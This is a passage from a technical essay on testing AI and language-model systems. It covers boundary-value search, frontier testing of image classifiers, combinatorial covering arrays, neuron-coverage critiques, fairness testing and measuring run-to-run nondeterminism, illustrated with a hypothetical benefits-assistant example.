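Here $d_o$ is the distance between the outputs and $d_i$ is the distance between the inputs. For the benefits assistant, $d_o$ can be 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they match, and $d_i$ can be the difference in income. If the assistant applies the rule correctly, incomes of 1,850 and 2,600 euros give a ratio of 1/750, while 2,000 and 2,001 euros give 1, the highest value possible with whole euros. The ratio resembles the slope of a curve, and Feldt and Dobslaw call its value for an input and its nearest neighbour the program derivative. For inputs that are not numbers, they suggest a distance based on file compression,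 in which two texts are close if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone.

They tried the idea on a program that adds two numbers and should reject negative inputs and any input or sum of 6 or more. They mapped the ratio across many pairs of numbers, and the map showed the edges of the permitted region without anyone reading the code. A map of a second program showed a larger region, because that program accepted sums the specification forbids.

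Dobslaw and colleagues later named this kind of search boundary value exploration and applied it to the date functions of the programming language Julia. They started at the latest date the language declares valid, about 252 trillion years from now, and moved forward one day at a time, comparing each output with the next. Julia kept accepting dates beyond its declared maximum. Then, between 7 and 8 October of one year, the output jumped from a correct date to a meaningless one with a negative year. The search found the actual boundary without needing the right output for any date, but someone still had to decide whether the program or the declared maximum was at fault.

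A search can also find the same boundary many times. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) points out that going from 28 to 29 February changes a valid date to an invalid one in both 2021 and 2022, so the second pair of dates adds little.

### Finding the boundary of an image classifier

Rules about incomes and dates at least give the tester a scale to move along. A system that recognises handwritten digits has no written rule for where a 5 becomes a 6, and its inputs are hundreds of pixel values. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, built a tool called DeepJanus to find what they call the frontier of behaviours. This is a set of pairs of similar inputs, where the system handles one member of each pair correctly and the other wrongly. For digits, the tool works as follows:

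1. It takes an image that the classifier labels correctly and converts it into a set of smooth curves.
2. It makes two copies and moves a point on one of the curves in one copy, so that the result still looks like handwriting.
3. It runs the classifier on both copies and calculates a margin for each, which is the classifier's confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any other. A negative margin means an error.
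4. It multiplies the two margins. If one copy is right and the other wrong, the product is negative and the pair lies on the frontier.
5. It keeps altering the most promising pairs, favouring those whose members are close to each other and far from the pairs already found.

Riccio and Tonella compared two digit classifiers, one with 99.1% accuracy on standard test images and one with 84.3%. People who looked at 90 misclassified frontier images from each recognised the intended digit in 69 from the better classifier and 82 from the poorer one. Only one person judged each image, but the difference was statistically significant. Most of the better classifier's frontier errors were still on digits that a person could read.

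The contrast was sharper for a simulated self-driving car that had to stay in its lane. DeepJanus altered the shape of the road, and the margin was how far the car stayed from leaving its lane. Riccio and Tonella counted a road as realistic if its tightest bend met American highway guidelines. Among 142 roads at the frontier, the well-trained car left its lane on only one that was realistic, and that road met the guideline by less than half a foot. The poorly trained car left its lane on 56 realistic roads out of 229. The well-trained car's boundary therefore lay almost entirely outside the conditions it was supposed to handle.

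DeepJanus accepts any wrong digit the classifier chooses. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, instead test the boundary between two particular classes. Their tool, Mimicry, uses an image generator that represents each picture as layers of numbers, where early layers control shape and later ones control colour. Mimicry first generates an image that the classifier labels correctly, say as a 5, and finds the second most likely label, say 6. It then generates a 6 and blends the two representations, using a separate mixing weight for each layer. An optimiser adjusts the weights until the classifier gives both labels nearly equal probability. If another label becomes the second most likely during this process, that label becomes the new target.

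The researchers tested Mimicry on five image collections, from handwritten digits to photographs of animals. They compared it with Sinvad, a tool that alters an image generator's settings at random, on all five collections, and with DeepJanus on the three simplest. Mimicry's images came closest to equal probability on all five, although its lead over Sinvad on handwritten digits was not statistically significant. Sinvad also tended to drift away from the boundary it started at. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the original class dropped out of the classifier's top two for 30% of Sinvad's images and none of Mimicry's.

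People could recognise a class from the collection in 96.5% of Mimicry's digit images, but in only 71% of its images based on ImageNet, the most complex collection. They saw one of the two intended classes in 25% of the ImageNet images, compared with 31% for Sinvad. An image that the classifier places exactly between a hen and an ostrich may look like neither to a person. In that case, the tester has found the boundary the classifier learned but has no expected boundary to compare it with.

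### Amounts, dates and lengths in text

Most language-model tasks fall between these cases, with some limits written in the prompt and others learned in training. When the limit is in the prompt, the tester can change it and keep the applicant's details the same. If the limit rises from 2,000 to 2,300 euros, the point where the assistant's decision changes should also rise by 300 euros. If it doesn't move, the assistant is probably using a figure from its training. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) tests for a related fault, in which a model asked for one US state's policy value, such as an income limit for public health insurance, gives another state's.

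*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that judge whether content is safe by changing the limit on what counts as safe. When the policy went from strict to lenient, at least 99% of the changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. But listing the conditions for "safe" first also made three of the judges more likely to answer "safe", although the order should not matter.

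For ages and dates, the tester has to settle what the rule means before choosing values. If an applicant moved to the area on 15 March 2025, the tester needs applications dated 14, 15 and 16 March 2026 to test the 12-month condition, but someone has to decide whether the twelfth month is complete on the 15th. If an applicant arrived on 29 February 2024, someone also has to decide which day counts as the anniversary. For an age limit, the tester needs the day before the birthday, the birthday and the day after. For a deadline, the tester needs the last permitted minute and the one after it, in a stated time zone.

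The correct decision can also change with time, even when the wording of a request stays the same. The agents Lin and colleagues tested include one for a bank, which may raise a card's daily withdrawal limit only once in 24 hours. It should therefore approve a request to raise the limit the first time and refuse the same request an hour later. The distance between the two texts is zero, so the ratio above is undefined unless the tester counts the account's history as part of the input.

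Lin and colleagues find such conditions by talking to the agent. A language model extracts statements from the agent's replies, each giving a condition and the expected behaviour, and writes tests from them. It then alters some of the tests, for instance by leaving out a required detail or setting an amount to zero. About half the tests were altered, and these revealed 10 of the 12 faults that an expert confirmed. The researchers also planted faults by rewriting eight passages of the policy for an airline agent and eight for a retail agent. The tests detected all eight airline faults but only four of the retail faults.

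One weakness of the method is that it infers the expected behaviour from the agent's own replies. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent follows its policy in most conversations. If the benefits assistant always told people the limit was 1,500 euros, the method would treat 1,500 euros as the correct limit.

Models can learn to behave differently beyond a certain input length, even if no policy mentions one. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how long a list can get before models miscount its items. Beyond that length, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the right total in 9 of 56 replies, although the last digit was right in 49. Many of its wrong totals were exactly 100 too low, such as 197 for 297. A tester who checked only short lists, or only the last digit, would have missed these errors. Models may also treat numbers differently where the digit count changes, as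 between 999 and 1,000. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) investigates this possibility in models' internal representations. Adding a few tests at such points takes little effort.

### A hundred questions from one template

A tester who doesn't know where a learned boundary lies can ask the same kind of question with many different values. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson do this for programming in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. One of their templates asks for a function that adds the even numbers in a list from position $p_1$ to position $p_2$. Filling in different positions produces a question neighbourhood, a family of nearly identical questions with different correct answers. The idea builds on contrast sets, but here the values determine the correct answer, so software can check every reply without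 an expert labelling each question.

The researchers wrote 60 templates and made 100 questions from each. They put every question five times to 22 models, at two settings of randomness, and collected 1.32 million replies. For a template with $M$ questions, each asked $R$ times, let $c_i$ be the number of correct replies to question $i$. They calculate three scores:

- accuracy, $\frac{1}{MR}\sum_i c_i$, the share of all replies that are correct
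- correctness potential, the share of questions with $c_i \geq 1$
- consistent correctness, the share of questions with $c_i = R$

The gap between the last two is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on some runs but not all. GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models, all from 2024 or earlier, had median consistent correctness of 98% to 99% at the least random setting. But each scored far below its usual level on 12 to 14 of the 60 templates. Averaging over a whole benchmark would largely hide these low scores.

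Some of the questions test extreme cases, such as one asking for all elements between positions 0 and 1, excluding both, where the correct result is always an empty list. People rarely ask this, but Honarvar and colleagues argue that software that writes prompts automatically might. They also found that testers can easily make mistakes when writing such questions. Two experienced programmers solved one question from each template and, in doing so, exposed ten unclear templates and ten faulty answer checks.

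### Searching for the even point

For the benefits assistant, the obvious scale in the template is income. Let $p(x)$ be the share of runs in which the assistant approves an applicant with income $x$. The tester can efficiently find the income at which $p(x)$ is one half by bisection, which means repeatedly testing the middle of a range and keeping the half that must contain that income.

Suppose the assistant approves every time at 1,000 euros and never at 3,000. The tester runs each income 20 times, since a single answer might be down to chance. These results are invented:

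| Income tested | Approvals in 20 runs | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros | 3 | 1,000–2,000 |
| 1,500 euros | 20 | 1,500–2,000 |
| 1,750 euros | 20 | 1,750–2,000 |
| 1,875 euros | 19 | 1,875–2,000 |
| 1,938 euros | 12 | 1,938–2,000 |
| 1,969 euros | 7 | 1,938–1,969 |
| 1,954 euros | 9 | 1,938–1,954 |

The tester stops here because 9 out of 20 is too close to half to show whether 1,954 euros is above or below the point where both decisions are equally likely. Including the two starting incomes, the search took 180 runs, compared with the 40,020 needed to test every whole-euro income from 1,000 to 3,000. The learned boundary is at roughly 1,950 euros, about 50 below the written one, and an applicant with exactly 2,000 euros, who qualifies, is refused in 17 of 20 runs.

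The results also show how gradual the change is. A common way to describe this is the logistic curve

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(x-\tau)/s}}$$

where $\tau$ is the even point and a larger $s$ means a shallower curve. Here $\tau$ is about 1,954 and $s$ about 27, so approvals fall from 90% to 10% over nearly 120 euros. A correct assistant would approve always at 2,000 euros and never at 2,001. Within the shallow stretch, two applicants with the same income can get different decisions by luck.

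The tester should read the reasons given for the 13 refusals at 1,969 euros, because different errors would produce the same even point. "Your income is above 2,000 euros" puts the applicant on the wrong side of the limit, "Your income is too close to the limit" adds a safety margin that isn't in the rule, and "the limit is 1,950 euros" misreads the rule.

Bisection only works if approval is above one half at one end of the range and below it at the other, which isn't guaranteed. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) fitted curves of this kind to the yes-or-no answers of 21 models deciding whether to act. In 9 of them, the observed share of "yes" answers, after smoothing, never reached one half, so the even point existed only on the fitted curve. The study also found that the answers changed abruptly, one unit below the boundary the rule required.

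The search also assumes that the curve crosses one half only once. If the assistant refused everyone earning between 1,100 and 1,200 euros, the search in the table would miss this, because it tests no income in that range. Such a curve is non-monotonic, meaning that it falls and then rises again. It breaks the "stronger case" relation, since a lower income would turn an approval into a refusal. *CBEval* (2024) found a jagged curve of this kind in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from that year. The model's preference for a stock should have declined steadily as the percentage loss on it rose, but it peaked at multiples of ten. So before bisecting, the tester should test incomes across the whole range, including round numbers and values close to them.

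### Written limits and vague judgements

A developer might object that unstable answers are normal near a boundary, because a model that moves gradually from near-certain approval to near-certain refusal has to pass through 50% somewhere.

The objection is right for vague judgements. Suppose the benefit also required "strong ties to the area". Caseworkers would disagree about the middling cases, and there would be no exact point at which the answer should change. The tester can still require that stronger ties never make approval less likely, that the explanation identifies close cases, and that answers are unstable only where people are also unsure. Riccio and Tonella's study illustrates the comparison with human uncertainty. On a scale from −2 to 2, people's average confidence in the frontier digits they recognised was 0.46 for the better classifier and 1.52 for the poorer one, so the poorer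 classifier was failing on digits that people found easy.

Under a written limit of 2,000 euros, every income is either within the limit or over it. If applicants report income in whole euros, the approval rate can drop from 100% at 2,000 euros to 0% at 2,001 without being 50% at any income they could report. One line of ordinary code can apply this limit correctly. The assistant makes an error if it refuses a qualified applicant at exactly 2,000 euros, even though the case is close.

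Many real decisions contain both a vague question and an exact one. The freelancer who earned 900 euros in March and 3,100 in April averages exactly 2,000. Whether to average the two months or count only the latest is open to argument, so an assistant that refuses because April's income was 3,100 euros has taken a defensible view. But an assistant that chooses to average the months and then refuses because 2,000 euros is over the limit has made a factual error, since 2,000 is not over the limit.

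## Testing unusual combinations of conditions

An assistant can apply each limit correctly on its own and still fail on a corner case, an input in which several unusual or extreme conditions hold at once. For example, an applicant might earn exactly 2,000 euros a month, have lived in the area for exactly 12 months and write a letter full of typing errors.

Testers sometimes confuse corner cases with boundary values, outliers and adversarial inputs. An otherwise ordinary applicant with an income of exactly 2,000 euros is a boundary value and not a corner case, because only one condition is extreme. An applicant who earns 90,000 euros a month is an outlier, because that income is far from most of the data, but the applicant plainly doesn't qualify. An adversarial input is built to make the system fail. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a set of guidelines on testing AI, defines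 an adversarial example as a slightly changed version of a working input that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. That definition requires the model to fail, whereas an input can be a corner case even if the assistant gets it right.

### Covering pairs instead of everything

The number of possible combinations grows too fast for anyone to test them all. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) describe a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, which makes $10^{20}$ combinations. Running them all at a million tests a second would take more than three million years. Most budgets allow a few hundred tests.

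Combinatorial interaction testing only requires every pair of settings, or every triple, to appear in at least one test. A list of tests that meets this requirement is called a covering array. This approach saves a lot of work because each test covers many pairs. On the 20-input device, a single test sets every input and so covers 190 pairs. There are 19,000 pairs of values, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that does it in 180.

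Whether testing pairs is enough depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, any test set that covers all pairs will include that combination. To find out how many conditions failures typically need, Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six.

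The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but says this does not guarantee finding every defect.

Only 109 of the 342 recalls in the medical study had enough detail to count the conditions. Failures that need many conditions are also harder to notice and reproduce, so they may be missing from such records. Testing all pairs was less effective on an early AI planner, which NASA used on its Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It found over 80% of the faults in some categories but only about half of those in the planner's engine and interfaces.

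### Nine tests for the benefits assistant

Suppose a tester of the benefits assistant varies four factors, each with three settings. Income and residence decide the case, while household and wording should make no difference. There are $3^4 = 81$ combinations, but nine tests cover every pair:

| Test | Monthly income | Residence | Household | Wording | Required decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
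| 1 | 1,200 euros | 6 months | Alone | Plain | Refuse (residence) |
| 2 | 1,200 euros | 12 months | Partner | Typing errors | Approve |
| 3 | 1,200 euros | 30 months | Children | Irrelevant details | Approve |
| 4 | 2,000 euros | 6 months | Partner | Irrelevant details | Refuse (residence) |
| 5 | 2,000 euros | 12 months | Children | Plain | Approve |
| 6 | 2,000 euros | 30 months | Alone | Typing errors | Approve |
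| 7 | 2,600 euros | 6 months | Children | Typing errors | Refuse (both) |
| 8 | 2,600 euros | 12 months | Alone | Irrelevant details | Refuse (income) |
| 9 | 2,600 euros | 30 months | Partner | Plain | Refuse (income) |

Any two settings of different factors appear together in exactly one test. For example, 12 months appears with typing errors in test 2, with plain wording in test 5 and with irrelevant details in test 8.

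The tests in the table would miss a fault in the case that opened this section. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses applicants who have an income of exactly 2,000 euros, exactly 12 months' residence and typing errors in their letter, but handles any two of these conditions correctly. Tests 2, 5 and 6 each contain only two of the three conditions, so the assistant passes them all. The nine tests include only 36 of the 108 possible triples. Covering all the triples would take 27 tests, a third of the full 81.

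The table can also miss a fault that needs only two conditions. Suppose the assistant refuses anyone who earns 1,200 euros and lives alone. That pair appears only in test 1, where the assistant should refuse anyway because the applicant has only six months of residence. The tester may still notice the fault if the assistant's stated reason doesn't cite residence. It is safer to add a second set of nine tests in which every income and every length of residence qualifies, so that any refusal is an error.

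### Does the interaction rule hold for learned systems?

In an ordinary program, a fault is often in a branch of the code that runs only when a few conditions hold. A neural network combines all parts of the input in long chains of weighted sums, so many small influences can together change an answer. There is less reason to expect two or three conditions to account for most of its failures.

In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested combinations of changes on models that answer questions about images. They degraded the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 400 combinations of one image change and one question change for each of 1,500 questions. In one example, a model still answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred or when the question contained misread characters, but answered "Brown"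 when both changes were made.

Two models from the Qwen family failed under at least one combination of changes on 26–29% of the questions they had passed under each change alone. Yet they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions, so an average over all the tests would have made them look almost perfect. When the researchers reran the failures and a matched set of passes, about 90% of the failures recurred and fewer than 1% of the passes became failures, so chance explains little of the failures.

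Wan and Wang then asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 combined tests per question:

| How the tester picks the 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover all pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The four factors paired here are the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the question change. Covering all pairs worked better than choosing at random but missed more than 40% of the affected questions. This doesn't strictly contradict Kuhn and colleagues, because a failure that depends on all four factors is still within their limit of six. But covering every four-way combination in this experiment means running all 400 tests, so their rule doesn't reduce the number of tests. The models also had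 at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail less often.

Average performance is easier to predict than individual failures. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) measured five models' accuracy under one or two changes and used the results to predict their accuracy under three or four. If the changes acted independently, a tester could multiply the shares of answers that stay correct under each one. A model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers correct under three separate changes would keep about 50% under all three. Because changes often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a separate model to make the predictions. Its error in estimating average accuracy was below 7% overall, but reached 11 percentage points where all three changes were severe. A tester can use such predictions to decide which conditions need attention, but not to identify the applicant who will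 get the wrong decision.

Combinatorial methods can work well when the set of possible changes is small. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, reordered the options in four-option questions. There are 23 ways to do this, but six orders are enough to put any three options in every possible sequence. On four subjects, those six orders found 78% to 100% of the questions on which GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model since superseded, changed its answer when tested with all 23. The comparison did not include six randomly chosen orders, so some of this success may come from the number of orders tried rather than the choice of orders. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found that the model sometimes answered differently when the order stayed the same. Each combination in a covering array may therefore need several runs on a language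 model, rather than the single run that is enough for ordinary software.

### Searching for corner cases automatically

Covering arrays need a list of factors, and the tester may not know which ones matter. Software can instead search for inputs that cause problems. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced an influential way to do this for neural networks. It altered images and kept those on which at least one of several similarly trained networks gave a different answer from the rest. Because it compared the networks' answers with each other, nobody had to label the altered images first. ISO/IEC calls this kind of comparison back-to-back or differential testing.

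A tester could do the same for the benefits assistant by sending generated applications to two different models and giving a clerk only the ones where the models disagree. Like any consistency check, this would miss errors that both models share.

DeepXplore also tried to activate as many parts of the networks as possible. In ordinary software, testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. This is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* reports that ten images were enough to run all of the code but activated fewer than 34% of the neurons, the small units that make up a network. It therefore proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input:

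$$\text{coverage}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N : \text{out}(n,x)>t \text{ for some } x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons and $T$ is the set of test inputs. Researchers hoped that tests with higher coverage would find more faults.

Researchers soon questioned this. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that the faults credited to high coverage came from the accompanying search for adversarial inputs. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a larger experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard methods for creating adversarial images to also reward activating more neurons. They varied the settings to produce 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two that steer a car, and checked whether sets with higher coverage were better.

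Only two of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 results, higher coverage also went with less natural images. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that neuron coverage may still have uses, but they warn against making it the goal of a search. They counted successful adversarial attacks as defects, so their results are weaker evidence about faults that ordinary inputs would trigger.

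*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of related work, confirmed that searches guided by coverage find fewer defects than searches that follow the network's gradients. Gradients show how each small change to the input would affect the output. But retraining a network on the inputs from gradient searches did not repair the defects that the coverage searches had found. The two methods therefore seem to find different faults, which is a reason to keep coverage as a supplement.

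Another response was to design a better measure, such as NLC, proposed in 2023, which replaced the threshold with the spread of the neurons' outputs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) found that this measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. NLC's designers suggested updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.4%.

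Neuron coverage also requires access to the model's internals, which testers of commercial language models usually lack. Methods that work only with text avoid this problem. Hyun, Babar and Ali (2025) use search algorithms to choose which changes to apply to a text. A language model can also propose the factors for a covering array. *Combinatorial test design model creation using large language models*, an early report from IBM, found that models easily supplied the necessary factors and values in common testing scenarios. For the benefits assistant, a model might suggest adding employment status or the language of the letter. Someone who knows the office's work should still check the list, because a model may overlook local complications such as seasonal pay.

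### Bias that appears only in combination

Unfair treatment can depend on a combination too. An assistant might give broad career advice to men and to young women, but suggest fewer options to older women. A test that varied only sex among young people, or only age among men, would miss this difference.

*GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) looks for such cases by combining several of the methods described so far. The tool starts from 15 sentence templates with gaps for attributes such as religion, occupation and income. It fills the gaps with values from different groups, then mutates the sentences, for instance by changing "financial hardship" to "severe financial hardship". It then moves attributes to their extremes, such as from old to young, and removes, replaces or reorders attributes to produce an altered input. A separate model classifies the tone of the replies to the original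 and altered inputs. If the tones differ when they should match, GenFair records a fault.

GenFair recorded faults in 73% of pairs for GPT-4 and 69% for Llama 3, compared with 54% and 51% for plain templates and 39% and 36% for an older tool, ASTRAEA. These figures don't show that GenFair found more unfairness, because some of its pass criteria are wrong. In one example, the source input describes a male nurse who "is recognized" for exceptional care, and the altered input a female nurse who "is not recognized" for it. GenFair requires the same tone for both, so a model that responds sensibly to the second sentence fails. The paper also gives the randomness setting as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another. With one reply per input, a setting of 0.7 would mean that some of the differences were due to chance.

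GenFair's "boundary values" are the ends of a scale, such as ages 18 and 65. Nothing in a request for career advice implies that the answer should change at those ages. To show that a bias depends on a combination of age and sex, a tester needs at least four otherwise identical inputs, for a younger man, an older man, a younger woman and an older woman. The bias depends on the combination if the replies to the older woman differ from the others by more than her age and sex would separately explain. GenFair reports its results by type of change and does not make this comparison.

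### Which generated cases are worth testing

Software that combines settings can produce cases that never occur. If the tester added age as a factor, a covering array might contain a 19-year-old who has lived in the area for 25 years. A wrong answer to that application harms nobody, and investigating it wastes time. But deleting the row may remove the only test of several other pairs, so the tester has to set the software to exclude the impossible combination before it builds the array.

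A realistic case is worth testing even if it is rare. If an office receives 400,000 applications a year, a combination that occurs once in 10,000 affects 40 people. The harm may also be greater in rare cases, for example if the affected applicants have just left hospital and have no other income.

The realism of altered inputs is hard to judge automatically. *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (2024) criticises earlier tools because many of their altered inputs were not valid. Arif and colleagues tried scoring how far altered images departed from normal ones, but found that two images could have the same score even when one was still recognisable and the other was not. They also warn against discarding every input that combines many changes, because bad weather and a poor camera often occur together.

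A tester cannot assume that a model will fail on combinations that are rare in its training data. In a pilot study with several older machine-learning methods, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that uneven coverage of combinations in the training data could raise or lower performance, and that adding more data did not always help. Records of real use are a better guide to which cases matter. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which must handle many combinations of light, weather, traffic and road markings. It calls for measures of how well the test environment covers the conditions the system will meet.

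### Missing, contradictory and out-of-scope inputs

Real applications are often incomplete or confused, and neither "approve" nor "refuse" may be the right response. The tester has to settle the expected behaviour for these cases as well:

| Application | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| 14 months' residence, no income given | Ask for the income |
| 6 months' residence, no income given | Refuse, since no income would make the applicant eligible |
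| 14 months' residence, letter says 1,850 euros, payslip says 2,150 | Ask which figure is right |
| 14 months' residence, letter says 1,850 euros, payslip says 1,900 | Approve, since both figures qualify, and note the difference |
| Request for a parking permit | Explain that the assistant doesn't handle permits, and make no decision |

An office might reasonably choose differently in the fourth case and ask about any discrepancy.

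Invariance and directional tests apply here too. If an application omits income and the assistant asks for it, rewording the application should not lead the assistant to approve it, but supplying the income should lead to a decision. The tester also needs complete applications to catch an assistant that always asks for more information. Adding "not stated" as a fourth setting for both income and residence raises the number of combinations from 81 to 144, but 16 tests can still cover every pair of settings.

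## Telling a real flip from random variation

When a tester runs each application only once, chance alone can produce many apparent flips. Suppose the benefits assistant approves a particular applicant with probability 0.9, whatever the wording. The tester runs the original application once and a reworded version once. The probability that the two decisions differ is

$$0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9=0.18$$

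because either run could be the one that ends in refusal. Among 1,000 applicants like this one, the tester would record about 180 flips, and the rewording would have caused none of them.

The noise floor for this applicant is therefore 18%. In general it is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of approval. It is zero if the assistant always makes the same decision and rises to 50% when approval and refusal are equally likely.

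Single runs reveal little even when the wording does matter. Let $p$ be the probability of approval for the original and $q$ the probability for the reworded version. Subtracting the average of the two noise floors from the rate at which single runs disagree gives

$$[p(1-q)+q(1-p)]-[p(1-p)+q(1-q)]=(p-q)^2$$

If the rewording lowers approval from 90% to 80%, one run of each wording will disagree 26% of the time. That is only one point above the average noise floor of 25%, even though the applicant's chance of approval has fallen by ten points. If the rewording instead raises approval to 95%, the two runs will disagree only 14% of the time. A tester who had measured the noise floor on the original wording alone would compare that 14% with a floor of 18% and miss the effect. Comparing approval rates over many runs of each wording is a better test.

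### Temperature zero

A tester might instead try to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but Zheng and colleagues noted that identical prompts can still get different replies.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

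The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends partly on the batch's size. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

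Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the top two tokens' scores must be for batching to change which one a model picks. They ran a very small Qwen model on each text alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared 32,640 token choices. Batching changed 62 of them (0.19%), while rerunning the texts alone changed none. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. If every token had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 300-token reply would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one change, although many of these changes would not affect the answer.

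A quick check for this kind of noise can be misleading. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect with inputs of 512 tokens, but with inputs of 384 tokens and batches of 8 or 16, it changed the gap between the top two scores in about 54% of choices. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a prompt whose output changed in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128.

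Software that always adds in the same order solves the problem. With it, all 1,000 of He's replies were identical, though in a separate speed test it took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. Storing numbers with more digits also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that this almost eliminated variation across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size.

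Both remedies require control of the server, which customers of commercial models don't have. Many can no longer set the temperature to zero either. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards and plans to return an error for it in future models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave it out, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only allowed temperature. For these models, the tester has to measure the noise by repeating runs.

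### Four measures of consistency

Suppose a model answers four yes-or-no questions, each in three wordings, where A is the original:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Its average accuracy of 58% doesn't show how the errors are spread. Let $N$ be the number of questions and $K$ the number of wordings, including the original. Let $y_{ik}$ be the answer to question $i$ in wording $k$, with $k=1$ for the original, and let $a_{ik}$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

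| Measure | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate: share of altered inputs whose answer differs from the original's | $\frac{1}{N(K-1)}\sum_i\sum_{k\geq 2}\mathbf{1}[y_{ik}\neq y_{i1}]$ | 37.5% |
| All-variants accuracy: share of questions right in every wording | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_k a_{ik}$ | 25% |
| Any-variant accuracy: share of questions right in at least one wording | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_k a_{ik}$ | 75% |
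| Worst-case score: accuracy in the least successful wording | $\min_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_{ik}$ | 50% |

The flip rate is the only one of these measures that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so it suits questions that nobody can check. It does not count wrong answers that stay the same across variants, such as the one to question 4. All-variants accuracy suits the benefits office, because applicants choose their own words and every wrong refusal matters.

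Any-variant accuracy indicates whether a model can answer a question at all, which helps a developer decide whether to improve the prompt or replace the model. A similar count is useful in security tests, where an attacker may need only one wording of a forbidden request to work. The worst-case score suits a company that will put the same instructions around every input and wants to know how much a poor choice of instructions could reduce performance. There are many other measures. For example, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes PromptSensiScore, which measures how much a model's responses vary across equivalent prompts.

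All-variants accuracy falls as the tester adds wordings. If a model is right 95% of the time in each of ten wordings and its errors are independent, it answers all ten correctly for only

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

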